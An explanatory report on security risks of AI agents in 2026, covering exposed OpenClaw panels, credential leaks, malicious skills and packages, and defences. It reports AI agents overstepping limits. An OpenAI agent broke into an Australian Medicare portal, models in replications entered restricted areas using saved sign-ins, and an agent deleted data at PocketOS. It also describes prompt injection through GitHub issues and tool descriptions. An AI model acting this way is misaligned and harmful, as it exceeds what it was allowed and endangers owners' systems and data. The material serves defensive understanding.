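Scanning companies count instances of a product by contacting a very large number of internet addresses and checking the replies for a feature that identifies it. Censys searched for page titles containing "Moltbot Control" or "Clawdbot Control" and found 21,639 instances on 31 January. That search would miss any panel whose title had already changed to the new name.

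SecurityScorecard also began with page titles and found 24,034 instances, close to Censys's result. It then searched for the panel's icon, the small picture in a browser tab, and its count rose to 40,214, of which 23,505 showed an active control panel. Some of the increase was probably growth during the investigation, which is how Techzine presents it, but the search method also changed, and the published figures don't separate the two effects.

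Counts over a longer period also run higher than counts for one day, because they include instances that appeared and disappeared. *OpenClaw (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))* (Cruz) reports that the security company Bitsight observed more than 30,000 instances between 27 January and 8 February. On 12 February, *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk* (Constantinescu, 2026) gave SecurityScorecard's latest figure as more than 135,000, sharply up from counts reported earlier the same day.

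Later figures come partly from search engines that let users query stored scan results. On 31 March, CyberDesserts ran a Censys query and found 63,070 instances that had answered a recent probe (*What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not*, 2026). In May, one search engine returned about 65,000 and another about 180,000. In the most recent scan, in July, Censys found more than 54,000 exposed control panels (Sabin, *Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks*, 2026).

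| Date in 2026 | Scan data from | Instances | What the count covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January | Censys | 21,639 | Pages with one of the two earlier product names in the title |
| 27 January to 8 February | Bitsight | More than 30,000 | Instances observed over 13 days |
| Early February | SecurityScorecard | 40,214 | Matches for the panel's icon, 23,505 of them with an active panel |
| 12 February | SecurityScorecard | More than 135,000 | Internet-facing instances |
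| 31 March | Censys | 63,070 | Matches for the product's network fingerprint on four ports |
| May | Two search engines | About 65,000 and about 180,000 | Results of two separate searches |
| July | Censys | More than 54,000 | Exposed control panels |

It would be a mistake to add the two figures for May. Both search engines cover the same internet, so many machines probably appear in both sets of results. If A and B are the two sets, the number of different machines is

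|A ∪ B| = |A| + |B| − |A ∩ B|

where the last term is the number of machines that appear in both. The sum is 245,000, but that is the right total only if the sets have no machine in common. If the larger set contains all of the smaller one, the total is 180,000. Even that may be too high, because one machine can appear twice in a single set if its address changes between scans or if it answers on several ports.

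The figures also show no clear trend. CyberDesserts concludes that exposure fell by about 53%, partly because of public warnings, but it compares counts from two different scanners, SecurityScorecard's 135,000 in February and Censys's 63,070 at the end of March. Censys's counts nearly tripled between the end of January and the end of March, then were somewhat lower in July. Those three counts also used different search criteria, so they are only a rough guide.

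*ASTELD* (2026), a paper proposing a way to classify agents, cites reports of more than 500,000 internet-facing OpenClaw instances, roughly nine times Censys's July figure. Using such a number requires knowing which scanner produced it, when, and what it counted as an instance.

### Reachable, vulnerable and breached

A scan can show that a panel is reachable from the internet, but whether a stranger can get in depends on its login and software version. Even a vulnerable panel may never be attacked. Sabin likewise cautions that Censys's July data don't establish that the exposed systems are open to attack.

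SecurityScorecard classed 12,812 instances as vulnerable to remote code execution, meaning an attacker could run commands on them. That is about a third of the 40,214 it found, so Techzine's headline, which describes more than 40,000 agents as vulnerable, overstates the result. ASTELD cites a similar number of directly exploitable instances, more than 15,000, but this is only about 3% of its much larger total. The share of exposed instances that appear exploitable therefore depends heavily on how many instances the scanner counted.

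A vulnerable instance has not necessarily been breached. Attackers could exploit one of the flaws fixed in January only if the owner opened a malicious page, so an outdated instance could remain untouched for months. SecurityScorecard linked 549 exposed instances to earlier data-breach activity, but this doesn't show that an intruder came in through OpenClaw or that the breach happened after someone installed it.

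Outsiders appear to search for these agents. *Scanning for AI Models* (Bruneau, 2026) describes probes for OpenClaw and other AI tools that began on 10 March, apparently all from one address. CyberDesserts found 9,993 addresses probing OpenClaw's usual port on 31 March. The monitoring company GreyNoise classed 3,282 of them as malicious. Other software uses that port too, so the figure doesn't measure attempts against OpenClaw alone.

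Scans can also understate the problem. Underhill (2026), in *OpenClaw’s Rapid Rise Exposes Thousands of AI Agents to the Public Internet*, points out that proxies and tunnels can hide instances from a direct scan, and that attackers can still target a panel with a login by guessing tokens or looking for weaknesses.

### The Binance theft

Keeping an agent off the public internet gives less protection when an intruder already controls an employee's computer. In October 2026, thieves stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The company's incident report describes how they used one of its internal AI tools during the theft.

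*Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) gives the company's account. In June, an engineer on the team responsible for the exchange's wallets downloaded a compromised developer tool he had found through a web search. Binance noticed the malware, gave him a new computer and changed his credentials, but the attackers had already learned what he worked on and who his colleagues were.

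In September, someone posing as a project director at a nonexistent company contacted a second engineer, who was looking for a new job. After several interviews, including a video call with a supposed chief executive, the engineer downloaded a coding test that contained malware.

On 20 October, the attackers used the compromised computer and the internal AI tool to gain control of systems used by two wallet developers. Nine days later, they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that approves transfers from Binance's wallets. Within four minutes they had taken 233.46 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP from five wallets, before moving on to bitcoin and other currencies. By 3 November, around $2.85 billion of the stolen assets had been frozen or intercepted. Binance has promised to cover customers' losses.

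Greig (2026) reports in *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* that the FBI and the US Secret Service blame TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking group, for the theft. North Korea denies it.

Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, argues that the AI tool was the only new element in the Binance hack. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, he lists the other steps as a poisoned package manager, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an overly broad deployment permission. "None of it required a model," he says. In his view, companies have spent years asking what attackers could do with AI and have paid too little attention to what attackers could do with the companies' own AI.

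The sequence of events supports much of this argument. The tool helped the attackers reach more computers, but the theft relied on stolen credentials and a script. Constantin opens by saying that the attackers used the tool to take control of the wallets, although the timeline that follows is more precise. Binance's account, as Constantin gives it, doesn't identify the tool or describe its permissions, so readers can't judge whether the attackers would have failed without it or reached the same two computers by other means.

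Segal's company sells a system for detecting suspicious activity in video calls, so it benefits from publicity about a theft that began with a fake interview. But Segal's advice, to run a stranger's code only on a disposable virtual machine and never on a work computer, doesn't depend on that product. Following that advice would probably have contained the damage from the coding test, and narrower permissions on the wallet service could have limited the theft even after the attackers had the credentials.

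### Remedies and how many operators applied them

The simplest protection for most owners of a personal agent is to let it listen only on the local address. They can still use it from elsewhere through an SSH tunnel, an encrypted connection that requires logging in to the computer. OpenClaw's *exposure runbook* advises operators to open the gateway more widely only once they can explain who can reach it, how those people sign in, and which agents and tools they can use.

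Authentication should stay on even for local use, with a long random token. OpenClaw now rejects blank tokens and the sample values in its instructions, and its audit command warns about tokens shorter than 24 characters. An operator who uses a proxy also has to check that it passes on the visitor's real address, because the gateway uses that address to tell outside requests from local ones.

OpenClaw installations need repeated security updates. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* reports that researchers filed 470 security advisories against OpenClaw between 31 January and 15 April, about six a day. The second wave of 150 arrived while the maintainers were still merging fixes for the first 73. The high number reflects close scrutiny, and not all the advisories describe serious flaws, but an installation that was not updated again after the January update would have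 missed nearly all the later fixes.

After an exposure, the owner also needs to change the gateway's token and every key, password and saved sign-in that the agent could read. Closing the port stops new visitors, but a copied key keeps working until its owner cancels it. OpenClaw's checklist for the gateway ends with a test that the old credentials no longer work, which is useful because some changes take effect only after a restart.

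Evidence on how many operators took these steps is limited. HEAL Security, using SecurityScorecard's data, reports that 78% of exposed instances were still running older versions after the January fixes came out. Scans don't detect agents that operators had moved to local-only access, so this figure probably overstates the share of all users who had failed to update.

Censys counted nearly 268,000 internet-facing systems running 44 AI-related products in July 2026, up from about 164,000 in October 2025. The most common product was n8n, which connects agents to other services. Of its nearly 114,000 visible installations, about 77,000 (68%) ran versions affected by at least one recently disclosed critical vulnerability. *Internet exposure of AI tools, ICS devices continues to grow* (Geller, 2026) reports that disclosures and hacking campaigns have done little to reduce the amount of important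 infrastructure left online.

CyberDesserts warns that a lower count doesn't prove owners have secured their agents. An agent that disappears from a scan keeps the same permissions and may share a machine with a database, as thousands of the agents visible in March appeared to do. Scans also can't detect whether an owner changed the stored keys, so the published counts don't show how many credentials from exposed agents still work.

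## How passwords, keys and tokens leak through agents

Credentials can leak even from an agent that outsiders can't reach. In ordinary work, people and programs copy passwords and keys into the agent's prompt, and the copies spread to places with weaker protection than a password store. Kenney and colleagues describe this as a chain of five stages: introduction, propagation, trigger, execution and persistence.

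### One API key through the five stages

Suppose a developer at an online shop wants to know why several refunds failed overnight. The developer pastes the API key for the shop's payment service into a chat with an agent and asks it to investigate. The agent can also get the key without anyone pasting it, by opening a source file or a tool's configuration that contains it.

The harness immediately adds the message to the prompt, and other parts of the system store the prompt's contents. Several of the copies in the table can therefore exist before the agent sends its first request to the payment service.

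| Copy | How it arises | Why deleting the pasted message doesn't remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt received by the model's provider | The harness sends the conversation to the model in every round. | The provider decides how long it keeps its own records. |
| Saved conversation | The harness stores the chat so that the user can return to it. | Backups and exported transcripts keep the old text. |
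| Agent's memory | The agent notes facts that may be useful in later sessions. | The notes are separate from the chat. |
| Generated code | The agent writes the key into a script. | The script is a separate file, and version control keeps its earlier versions. |
| Logs and error messages | A failed request prints its own contents. | The logging system has its own copy, often on another machine. |

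GitGuardian, which sells tools for detecting leaked secrets, examined 6,943 machines compromised in one software supply-chain attack. It found 33,185 different secrets, each appearing about nine times on average (294,842 occurrences in total), which gives a rough idea of how much duplication is normal. More than half of the machines were automated build servers, which may well share settings, so agents aren't necessarily responsible for the duplication.

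A stored copy of a key does no harm until something discloses or misuses it. The trigger may be an injected instruction to reveal the key, a malicious reply from a tool, or an ordinary error, such as attaching the script to a public bug report. At the execution stage, someone uses the key for whatever it permits, which for a broad key could include reading customers' payment records or sending refunds.

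The last stage is persistence. The payment service checks only that the key is valid, so a copy works on any machine until the key expires or the shop cancels it. Many leaked keys stay valid for years. Cancelling the key is the only step that makes every copy useless, including those the developer doesn't know about.

### Copies in the agent's own files

Claude Code's approval prompt is a safeguard, but it can also leave a copy of a password on disk. When Claude Code asks for approval to run a command, the user can choose "Don't Ask Again". The harness then saves the command's text in a settings file in the developer's project folder so that it can recognise the command next time. If the command included a password, the file does too, and a developer who uploads the whole folder to a public repository publishes the password.

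Apiiro, a company that sells security for agents, searched public GitHub repositories for such files. InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) reports that Apiiro found 1,122 secrets in local settings files and 1,160 in repositories' histories, shared settings files and saved chat transcripts. The Hacker News' *Claude Code's “Don't Ask Again” File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026) reports 2,539 credentials in 1,994 repositories, and its headline gives 1,122 as the number of public copies of the file. InfoQ's figures add up to 2,282, so the exact count is uncertain, but both articles put it above 2,000 and attribute the leaks to the same feature.

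In a post on ironPeak's website, a writer who works in security describes making the mistake. The writer had been approving commands after glancing at them for half a second, and later noticed the settings file in the repository's history. It contained database passwords and API keys that the writer had passed to the commands. The writer argues that developers don't know these folders can contain secrets, and that the tools don't always warn them.

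People also write keys into instruction files, which hold standing instructions that a harness adds to the prompt. A key in such a file can reach the model in every session without anyone pasting it again. *The New .env*, a survey of these files by the security vendor Radware, found that keys for Google's Gemini were the most common, but it also found connection strings for live databases with the passwords included. Two-thirds of the projects that exposed a key this way didn't repeat it in any other document, which suggests that many developers wrote the key down specifically for the agent. However, the comparison covered documents such as setup guides and change logs, so the key could still have been elsewhere in the code.

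### Skills that print their credentials

Chen and colleagues ran skills to see whether they leaked credentials. They drew a random sample of 17,022 skills, a tenth of the SkillsMP marketplace, and searched the instructions and code for signs of credential handling, which left 3,156 candidates. They installed each candidate in an isolated container with Claude Code and supplied fake credentials, each with a unique marker to trace where it went.

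Each candidate skill ran three times on a normal request and three times with a hostile instruction planted in material it would read. Many of the 1,427 skills that behaved suspiciously were only sending a credential to the service it belonged to. Three of the researchers reviewed all 1,427 by hand and confirmed leaks in 520, or 3.1% of the whole sample, with 1,708 separate issues. Careless development explained the leaks in 437 skills, and the other 83 were built to steal or attack.

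Debug logging accounted for 1,007 of the 1,371 issues in the careless skills (73.5%). Programmers often print a program's internal values while testing it, and these can include an access token. If they forget to remove the print command from an ordinary program, the token appears in the terminal of whoever runs it. An agent's harness, however, captures the output and adds it to the prompt. One skill for Google Workspace printed its access tokens this way, and anyone able to question the agent could then have asked for them.

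Chen and colleagues call 466 of the 520 skills (89.6%) exploitable, meaning that they leaked a credential through at least one channel while running. This measures how often skills make a theft possible, but it doesn't show how many users lost a credential. In 394 skills, the credential appeared in program output in the user's own session, so an outsider would still need a way to get it out. In 237 skills, the leak depended mostly on the planted instruction, and one success in three attempts was enough to count. Only 68 skills sent credentials to an attacker.

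Another 107 skills contained credentials written directly into their published files. About 72% of these showed signs of AI-assisted development, such as a mention of Copilot or Claude in the notes that accompany code changes. Chen and colleagues suggest that coding assistants may be spreading the habit. But they don't report how many skills without such credentials showed the same signs, so the share may be just as high among those.

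A smaller group of skills passed credentials as part of a command, where other programs on the same machine may be able to read them. Five skills left them in temporary files, histories or similar places. One of the five wrote a private software-signing key to a folder open to every user on most Unix systems.

The researchers reported all the affected skills, and developers fixed 91.6% of the cases with credentials in the files. But the same credentials remained in more than 50 forks, independent copies of a repository. Forks don't automatically receive changes from the original, and the original developer can't edit them. The paper is inconsistent about how many repositories had removed their secrets. It gives 107 in one place, but 91.6% of 107 is 98. With either number, the forks still contain the credentials.

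### Leak rates in public code

GitGuardian, which scans public code on GitHub, reported that 3.2% of commits (saved sets of changes) made with Claude Code's assistance in 2025 leaked a secret, compared with 1.5% of all public commits.

This comparison doesn't show that Claude Code caused the extra leaks. People may use it more for new projects that connect to many outside services, or for larger commits, and either would raise the leak rate even without the tool. A better test would compare similar commits from similar developers with and without the tool. GitGuardian cautions against blaming the tool alone, because developers decide what to accept and publish. The company also benefits from concern about leaked secrets.

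GitGuardian counted 28.65 million new secrets in public commits in 2025, 34% more than in 2024, but the number of commits grew by 43%, so secrets per commit fell by about 6%. The 34% figure is uncertain. It implies about 21.4 million secrets in 2024, but Kenney and colleagues quote the company's previous report as counting 23.8 million, which would make the increase only about 20%. GitGuardian may have changed its detectors or how it handles duplicates between the two reports.

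The figures for MCP servers more closely reflect how people set up agents. GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets in MCP-related configuration files and confirmed that 2,117 (8.8%) were valid. Some of the others may also work, since many kinds of secret can't be checked automatically. GitGuardian puts much of the blame on setup guides, whose instructions often include writing the key directly into the configuration file. A developer who follows such a guide and then publishes the project with that file leaks the key.

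About 28% of the incidents GitGuardian examined began outside code repositories, in workplace tools such as Slack and Jira. People paste passwords there when something is broken and a colleague needs access quickly. An agent with permission to search a company's messages can come across these passwords while looking for something else.

### Credentials that an agent finds for itself

*'I leaked secrets'* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that couldn't find its configuration file during a routine code review, so it read all of the computer's environment variables and leaked working passwords. Over ten sessions, it repeatedly read entire configuration files, and it later reported leaking production passwords and tokens for a human-resources system.

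Agents often read a whole file to find one line. This does no harm with source code, but with a configuration file, every password in it enters the prompt. Udinmwen attributes the repetition of such leaks to agents' lack of institutional memory. A warning given in one session may be missing from the next, whereas a harness rule that blocks access to the file applies to every session.

The evidence for this case is thin and rests partly on the agent's own account. TechRadar also tags its article with a product from the security vendor NordLayer, so a company with something to sell may have supplied the story.

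### The Australian health portal

On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a government portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. The internal agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, and its task was to research medical spending. After trying and failing to get non-public data from another government body, it retrieved both public and non-public data from the Medicare portal.

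OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of training and evaluation runs. It emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, on 10 September. According to the email, the model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions "without a private account or password". It had read parts of the server's internal program files and settings and created a small test file. OpenAI had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, personal information or patients' records.

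iTnews' *OpenAI agent accessed "credentials" via Medicare data portal* contradicts the email on one of these points. Settings files often contain credentials, so a later review may have found some in the material that the agent had read. That wouldn't establish that the agent used them. In OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), published on 28 September, the company apologised both for the unauthorised access and for its handling of the response.

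Wang and colleagues included the incident in their ROGUE-AI replications but changed how the agent gets access. In their version, the agent works in a browser with a saved sign-in for a statistics portal, and that sign-in opens a restricted area that the task doesn't require. The five models entered the restricted area in 14 of 15 incident runs and none of the 30 control runs. GPT-5.6-luna was the model that stayed out in the remaining incident run. In a further series, GPT-5.6-luna entered the area in 21 of 30 incident runs and none of 60 control runs.

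The zeros partly reflect the design, since the controls leave even a reckless agent no way to cause the harm. The 14 of 15 result is more informative because it shows that current models will readily use an available sign-in without being told to. It isn't evidence about how the real agent got in, since OpenAI's email describes a flaw in the server and doesn't mention any use of an account.

The researchers also tested a defence that refused to fill in a saved password on any site the user hadn't named. When they added a button that reused the existing session, GPT-5.6-luna pressed it in one of three runs. The defence didn't prevent this because the browser was already signed in and didn't need a password. A separate browser profile with no saved sign-ins would have left no session to reuse.

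### Keeping the key out of the model's sight

Most of the copies in the shop example exist because the key entered the prompt. A credential vault prevents this by storing the key outside the agent and using it on the agent's behalf. The shop's administrator would save the payment key in the vault with the address of the payment service. When the agent needs the refund records, it prepares a request that names the connection but doesn't contain the key. A trusted service checks that the request is going to the right address, adds the key, sends the request and returns only the reply to the agent.

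Kenney and colleagues tested a design of this kind, their own employer's Corvic Security Vault, on 27 September 2026. They ran 16 probes from inside the environment where its agents' code runs, and wrote down the expected result of each probe in advance. There were two experiments, one with access only to a GitHub connection and the other with access only to a connection to FRED, an economic data service.

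One probe had to succeed to show that the system was not preventing leaks simply by blocking everything. This request to GitHub returned the identity of the signed-in account, although the code that sent it held no credential. With the other probes, the researchers looked for the key in places where it should not have been. They found nothing resembling a credential in the 20 environment variables or in 12 common storage locations. They also sent requests to three "echo" services, which return whatever they receive, and no key came back. Requests to an unrelated service that requires a key failed for lack of one, even while the GitHub connection was active. Attempts to reach the addresses from which cloud servers get their credentials timed out.

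Storing keys centrally doesn't ensure that each connection is set up correctly. All 16 probes gave the expected result, but the FRED request failed because the vault put the key in the part of the request where most services read it, and FRED requires it somewhere else. No key leaked.

The sixteen successes are encouraging evidence that the basic separation works in this configuration, but they don't show how well the vault would withstand a determined attacker. The probes were few and chosen by people with an interest in the outcome, and each connection was tried under favourable conditions. The researchers didn't test what happens if an approved service redirects the request elsewhere or an attacker takes it over, and they didn't examine how the vault encrypts stored keys.

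A vault also gathers many credentials in one place. In June 2024 the AI platform Hugging Face disclosed unauthorised access to the secrets that users had stored for their hosted applications, and advised affected users to replace them. Kenney and colleagues note that the disclosure doesn't establish that anyone stole or abused every secret. The incident shows why a company that relies on a vault needs a quick way to replace everything in it.

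The larger limitation is that an agent can misuse a key it has never seen. Suppose the shop's agent misreads its task and requests refunds for every order from the previous day. The vault adds the key to each request, and the payment service accepts them all because the key permits refunds. An injected instruction could cause the same refunds, making the agent a confused deputy.

Kenney and colleagues rate several threats before and after adding a vault, using the score

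priority = likelihood × impact

where each factor runs from 1 to 5. The score for a secret pasted into a prompt falls from 25 to 4. For prompt injection it falls from 25 to 12, and for a connection with too many privileges only from 20 to 15. These are the researchers' own judgements and not measurements, but the order is plausible, since a vault doesn't narrow what the payment service will accept.

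### Short-lived and narrowly scoped tokens

A token's scope is the set of rights attached to it. For the refund investigation, the shop could give the agent a token that expires after an hour and only lets it read refund records. The agent can still find out why the refunds failed, but if it tries to issue a refund, the payment service rejects the request, regardless of what the agent has read or misunderstood. This applies least privilege at the service, so it still works if the harness fails to stop the request.

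Kenney and colleagues recommend separate identities for reading and writing, and tokens tied to individual users rather than a shared administrator's token. Where a provider allows it, the token should also work for only one service or set of data. Such limits are meant to prevent incidents like the one at the software company PocketOS, where an agent deleted data using a token with much wider rights than its purpose required.

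A short lifetime addresses the persistence stage, because someone who finds an hour-long token in last month's logs can't use it. But many services also issue a refresh token, a longer-lived credential that a program exchanges for new access tokens. The Google Workspace skill that Chen and colleagues examined printed both kinds, so the expiry of the access token would have offered little protection. A one-hour limit also does little against a fast theft like the Binance one, in which the thieves emptied five wallets of one currency within four minutes.

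There is little direct evidence on how well narrow scopes work for agents. Wang and colleagues tested them as part of a group of defences that also includes lists of permitted actions and spending caps, and they don't report results for scoped tokens separately. Across the five models, 26 of 730 runs with a defence from this group ended in harm (3.6%). When the researchers changed the form of the harmful action to get past the defence, the figure rose to 98 of 352 (28%). The successful variants they describe got around checks on the wording or location of an action. A token that lacks the right to issue refunds should be harder to get around, because the payment service would refuse the request in any form.

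Narrow tokens also take work to maintain, because someone has to know which tokens exist, who owns them, what they permit and when they expire. Kenney and colleagues advise organisations to keep such an inventory and to rehearse cancelling and replacing tokens. Some providers offer only keys with full rights to the account. In that case the shop can route the agent's requests through its own service, which passes requests to read refund records on to the provider and rejects all others.

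## Compromised packages, skills and tools

A package, skill, extension or MCP server usually runs with the agent's access, so anyone who controls one can use that access too. If the owner installs an attacker's software, the attacker doesn't need an exposed agent or a leaked key.

### Why installing a component is a security decision

A user typically approves a skill once. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that a skill's instructions and scripts then keep their authority in later sessions. The skill format has no binding declaration of the files and network addresses a skill needs, so the user can't check its behaviour against one. The ChatGPT plugins that OpenAI offered until April 2024 were safer in this respect because they ran on their providers' servers, could perform only the operations they had declared, and were reviewed before publication.

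*Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a skill that the security research team Cato CTRL built in December 2025 to show how much a single approval can permit. The skill appeared to make animated images. Once approved, it could, without any further prompt, download and run ransomware, which encrypts files so that criminals can demand payment.

A component can also do harm through text alone. *Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) points out that when an agent connects to an MCP server, the descriptions of the server's tools go into the prompt, where the model treats them as trusted context. With skills, the harness first shows the model only a name and a short description. The model then decides when to load the full instructions, from a file the user may never have opened. An agent in unattended mode may even find, install and run a suitable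 package before the user knows the package exists.

Companies often check skills less carefully than other software. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied this with Transurban, a toll road operator, in *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents*. Engineers there get skills from public marketplaces, copied repositories and colleagues, and the files rarely go through code review before an agent uses them.

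A component can be dangerous in four ways. It may be malicious from the start, or its publisher may add something harmful after users have approved it. An attacker may take over a publisher that users trust. Finally, a model may invent a package name, and someone may then register it.

### Malicious from the start: the ClawHub campaign

ClawHub is a public marketplace for OpenClaw's skills. Li and colleagues report that a coordinated campaign in February 2026 used at least 1,184 skills there to deliver programs that steal credentials.

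Other counts are lower. *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites a March report by Cisco that the campaign, known as ClawHavoc, had planted more than 800 malicious skills, roughly a fifth of the marketplace. *MalSkillBench* (2026) collected 703 from ClawHub's public repositories. A *Technical Report* (2026) on the skill ecosystem confirmed only 76 by hand, because its researchers didn't have time to review everything their scanner had flagged.

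These counts cover different dates and use different standards of proof. They also include many copies, since attackers republish the same skill under different skill and author names. A thousand malicious skills may therefore be the work of very few people. *MalSkillBench* concludes that its 703 examples reflect a few large campaigns.

Of those 703 skills, 607 (86.3%) were presented as useful but required the user or agent to first install another program, which was the malware. A check of the skill's own scripts may find nothing wrong because the harmful code is in that separate program.

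*Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) found two main goals among 82 malicious skills disguised as harmless ones. Some searched the computer for keys and sent them to the attacker, and others used a setup step to install malware. One skill for financial queries worked as advertised but sent every request, including portfolio identifiers and session tokens, through the attacker's server.

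The number of malicious skills on a marketplace doesn't show how many people installed them. Li and colleagues cite a later campaign that ran throughout July 2026, reached more than 1.7 million installations, and collected SSH keys, cloud credentials and package-publishing tokens. Some of those installations were on automated build servers, which may install the same component many times, so the number of victims could be much smaller.

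### Changed after approval: postmark-mcp

The MCP server postmark-mcp let agents send email through Postmark, a delivery service, but Postmark hadn't published it. *AIAUTHZ* (Kodathala, 2026), which proposes a system for authorising agents' actions, cites a secondary source reporting that the server had 15 clean releases before a version included code that passed users' emails to an outsider.

A careful user could have read the code of any of the first 15 releases, found nothing wrong and approved the server. If the server then updated automatically, the user would have received the harmful version under the old approval. The agent would have had little chance of noticing either, because it would have asked the server to send a message and received an accurate confirmation that the message was sent.

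### Trusted publishers taken over

In July 2025, an intruder inserted an instruction into an official release of the Amazon Q coding assistant for the VS Code editor. The instruction told an agent to delete the user's files and cloud resources. Amazon found that the instruction did not run. Users had little reason to be suspicious, because the release came from Amazon through the usual channel.

If such an instruction ran, many agents could act on it at about the same time. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, considers a variant in which the instruction lies dormant in a popular component until an ordinary-looking email activates it. Matsuoka found no public case of the full sequence up to 5 August 2026, although each part has occurred in experiments or real incidents.

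In August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a widely used build tool. The added code collected credentials and posted them in public GitHub repositories. It also looked for AI coding agents on the victim's computer and tried to use them as confused deputies, running them without approval prompts to search for more secrets.

An agent helped make another compromise possible. In December 2025, the developers of Cline, a coding agent, set up an automated workflow to sort new issues (bug reports and requests) on GitHub. Claude read each issue and could run shell commands, and any GitHub user could open an issue. Cline's *Post-mortem* acknowledges that an attacker could therefore plant instructions in an issue's title. The attacker could then interfere with the nightly release process, which had access to the credentials for publishing Cline.

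The security researcher Adnan Khan reported the weakness on 1 January 2026. Cline didn't deal with the report until Khan made it public on 9 February. It then removed the workflow within 30 minutes. But when Cline replaced its credentials, it deleted the wrong token for npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages, and left the exposed one active. Cline had checked a management page, which showed no active tokens. On 17 February, someone used the exposed token to publish a version of Cline's command-line tool that also installed OpenClaw. Cline replaced that version about eight hours later.

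Cline says the release contained no malicious code, which seems right. It also says that OpenClaw is a legitimate project that poses no security risk, but this understates the risk. OpenClaw had fixed three serious vulnerabilities less than three weeks earlier, and the release installed a second agent on the computers of people who hadn't asked for one. Endor Labs' *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw* still rates the overall impact as low.

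The compromise of LiteLLM was more serious. LiteLLM is a package that gives programs a common way to call many language models, and some agent frameworks and MCP servers install it automatically. On 24 March 2026, attackers uploaded two malicious versions to PyPI, the main registry of Python packages. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the added code appeared to search for SSH keys, database passwords, cloud credentials and environment variables, encrypt them and send them to an outside address. LiteLLM advised anyone who had installed either version to treat every credential on the machine as stolen.

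LiteLLM's maintainers believe the attack began with Trivy, a security scanner they used in their release process. Attackers had compromised Trivy and reportedly used stolen credentials to reach LiteLLM's publishing system.

Accounts differ on how long the packages were available. LiteLLM says PyPI quarantined them after about 40 minutes, whereas Kodathala cites a report of about 47,000 downloads over three hours. Dholakia and Jaff write in *Security Townhall Updates* that the packages were fully deleted by 16:00 UTC, more than five hours after the first upload. LiteLLM's warning covers everyone who installed the package in that period. Automated systems probably made many of the downloads, so 47,000 is not a count of victims.

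### Package names that models invent

Language models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. An attacker can register one of these names and publish malware under it, which is known as slopsquatting. Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation coined the term, according to *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026). The attack is more dangerous with an agent than with a chatbot because the agent may install the package itself. *PackMonitor* (2026) warns that the attacker's code then runs in the agent's environment.

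Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, measured how often recent models name packages that don't exist. He gave nearly 40,000 programming questions to each of five models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, then checked the package names in their answers against PyPI and npm. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of package mentions referred to packages that didn't exist when the model answered. In a 2024 study that used the same questions, the average was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open-source ones.

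All five models invented 104 of the same package names. An attacker who registered one of these could reach users of several companies' models at once. But registries block some invented names because they are too similar to existing ones or fall in a namespace reserved for an organisation.

Churilov also checked how many invented names someone had registered about six months later. The answer was 25 of 2,282, or 1.1%. One of the 25 had carried malware, and he didn't inspect the contents of most of the others. Multiplying the two rates gives a rough idea of the exposure:

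share of mentions that lead to a newly registered package ≈ 0.04 × 0.011 ≈ 0.0004

That is about one mention in 2,300, and most of these packages may be harmless. The estimate assumes that people register common and rare invented names equally often. A sensible attacker would register the common ones, which would make the true share higher.

Part of Churilov's own list was accidentally public for six months, which let him test whether publishing the names attracts attackers. Someone registered 1 of the 104 published names and 24 of the 2,178 unpublished ones, or about 1% of each group. The test was too small to rule out a moderate effect.

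At least 23 of the names the models suggested had already hosted malware, which the registries later removed. This suggests that the danger is real but still uncommon. However, the study covers models answering questions, and an agent that looks up a package before installing it might make fewer mistakes. Such a lookup shows only that a package exists, so it would not catch a name that an attacker has already registered.

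### Why surveys of skills disagree

Surveys differ widely in how dangerous they make skills appear. *Agent Skills in the Wild* scanned 31,132 skills in December 2025 and reported that 26.1% had at least one vulnerability. A month later, *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 98,380 skills from the same two marketplaces and confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16%. The first share is about 160 times the second, even though the two teams have several members in common.

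Most of the difference comes from what the surveys count. The 26.1% includes skills built to steal, skills with careless mistakes, and skills with features that might enable harm, such as access to more files than they need. Even failing to specify the version of another package counts. The scanner flagged 67.4% of the security-testing skills in one sample, many of which presumably do risky things by design.

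Scanner errors don't explain the gap. In a check against skills that people had labelled, 86.7% of the scanner's alarms were correct (its precision), and it found 82.5% of the vulnerable skills (its recall). A rough correction is

true share ≈ flagged share × precision / recall = 26.1% × 0.867 / 0.825 ≈ 27%

The false alarms and missed cases nearly cancel out if the scanner does as well on the full collection as on the labelled skills.

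The later survey counted a skill as malicious only if it showed both harmful behaviour and signs of intent. The researchers first searched all the skills for suspicious patterns, which left 4,287 candidates. They ran each candidate in an isolated container with fake credentials and recorded its network traffic and file access. Suspicious behaviour appeared in 762 of them. Two researchers reviewed those by hand and confirmed 157 as malicious. A single actor was responsible for 54.1% of the confirmed skills. The marketplaces removed all 157.

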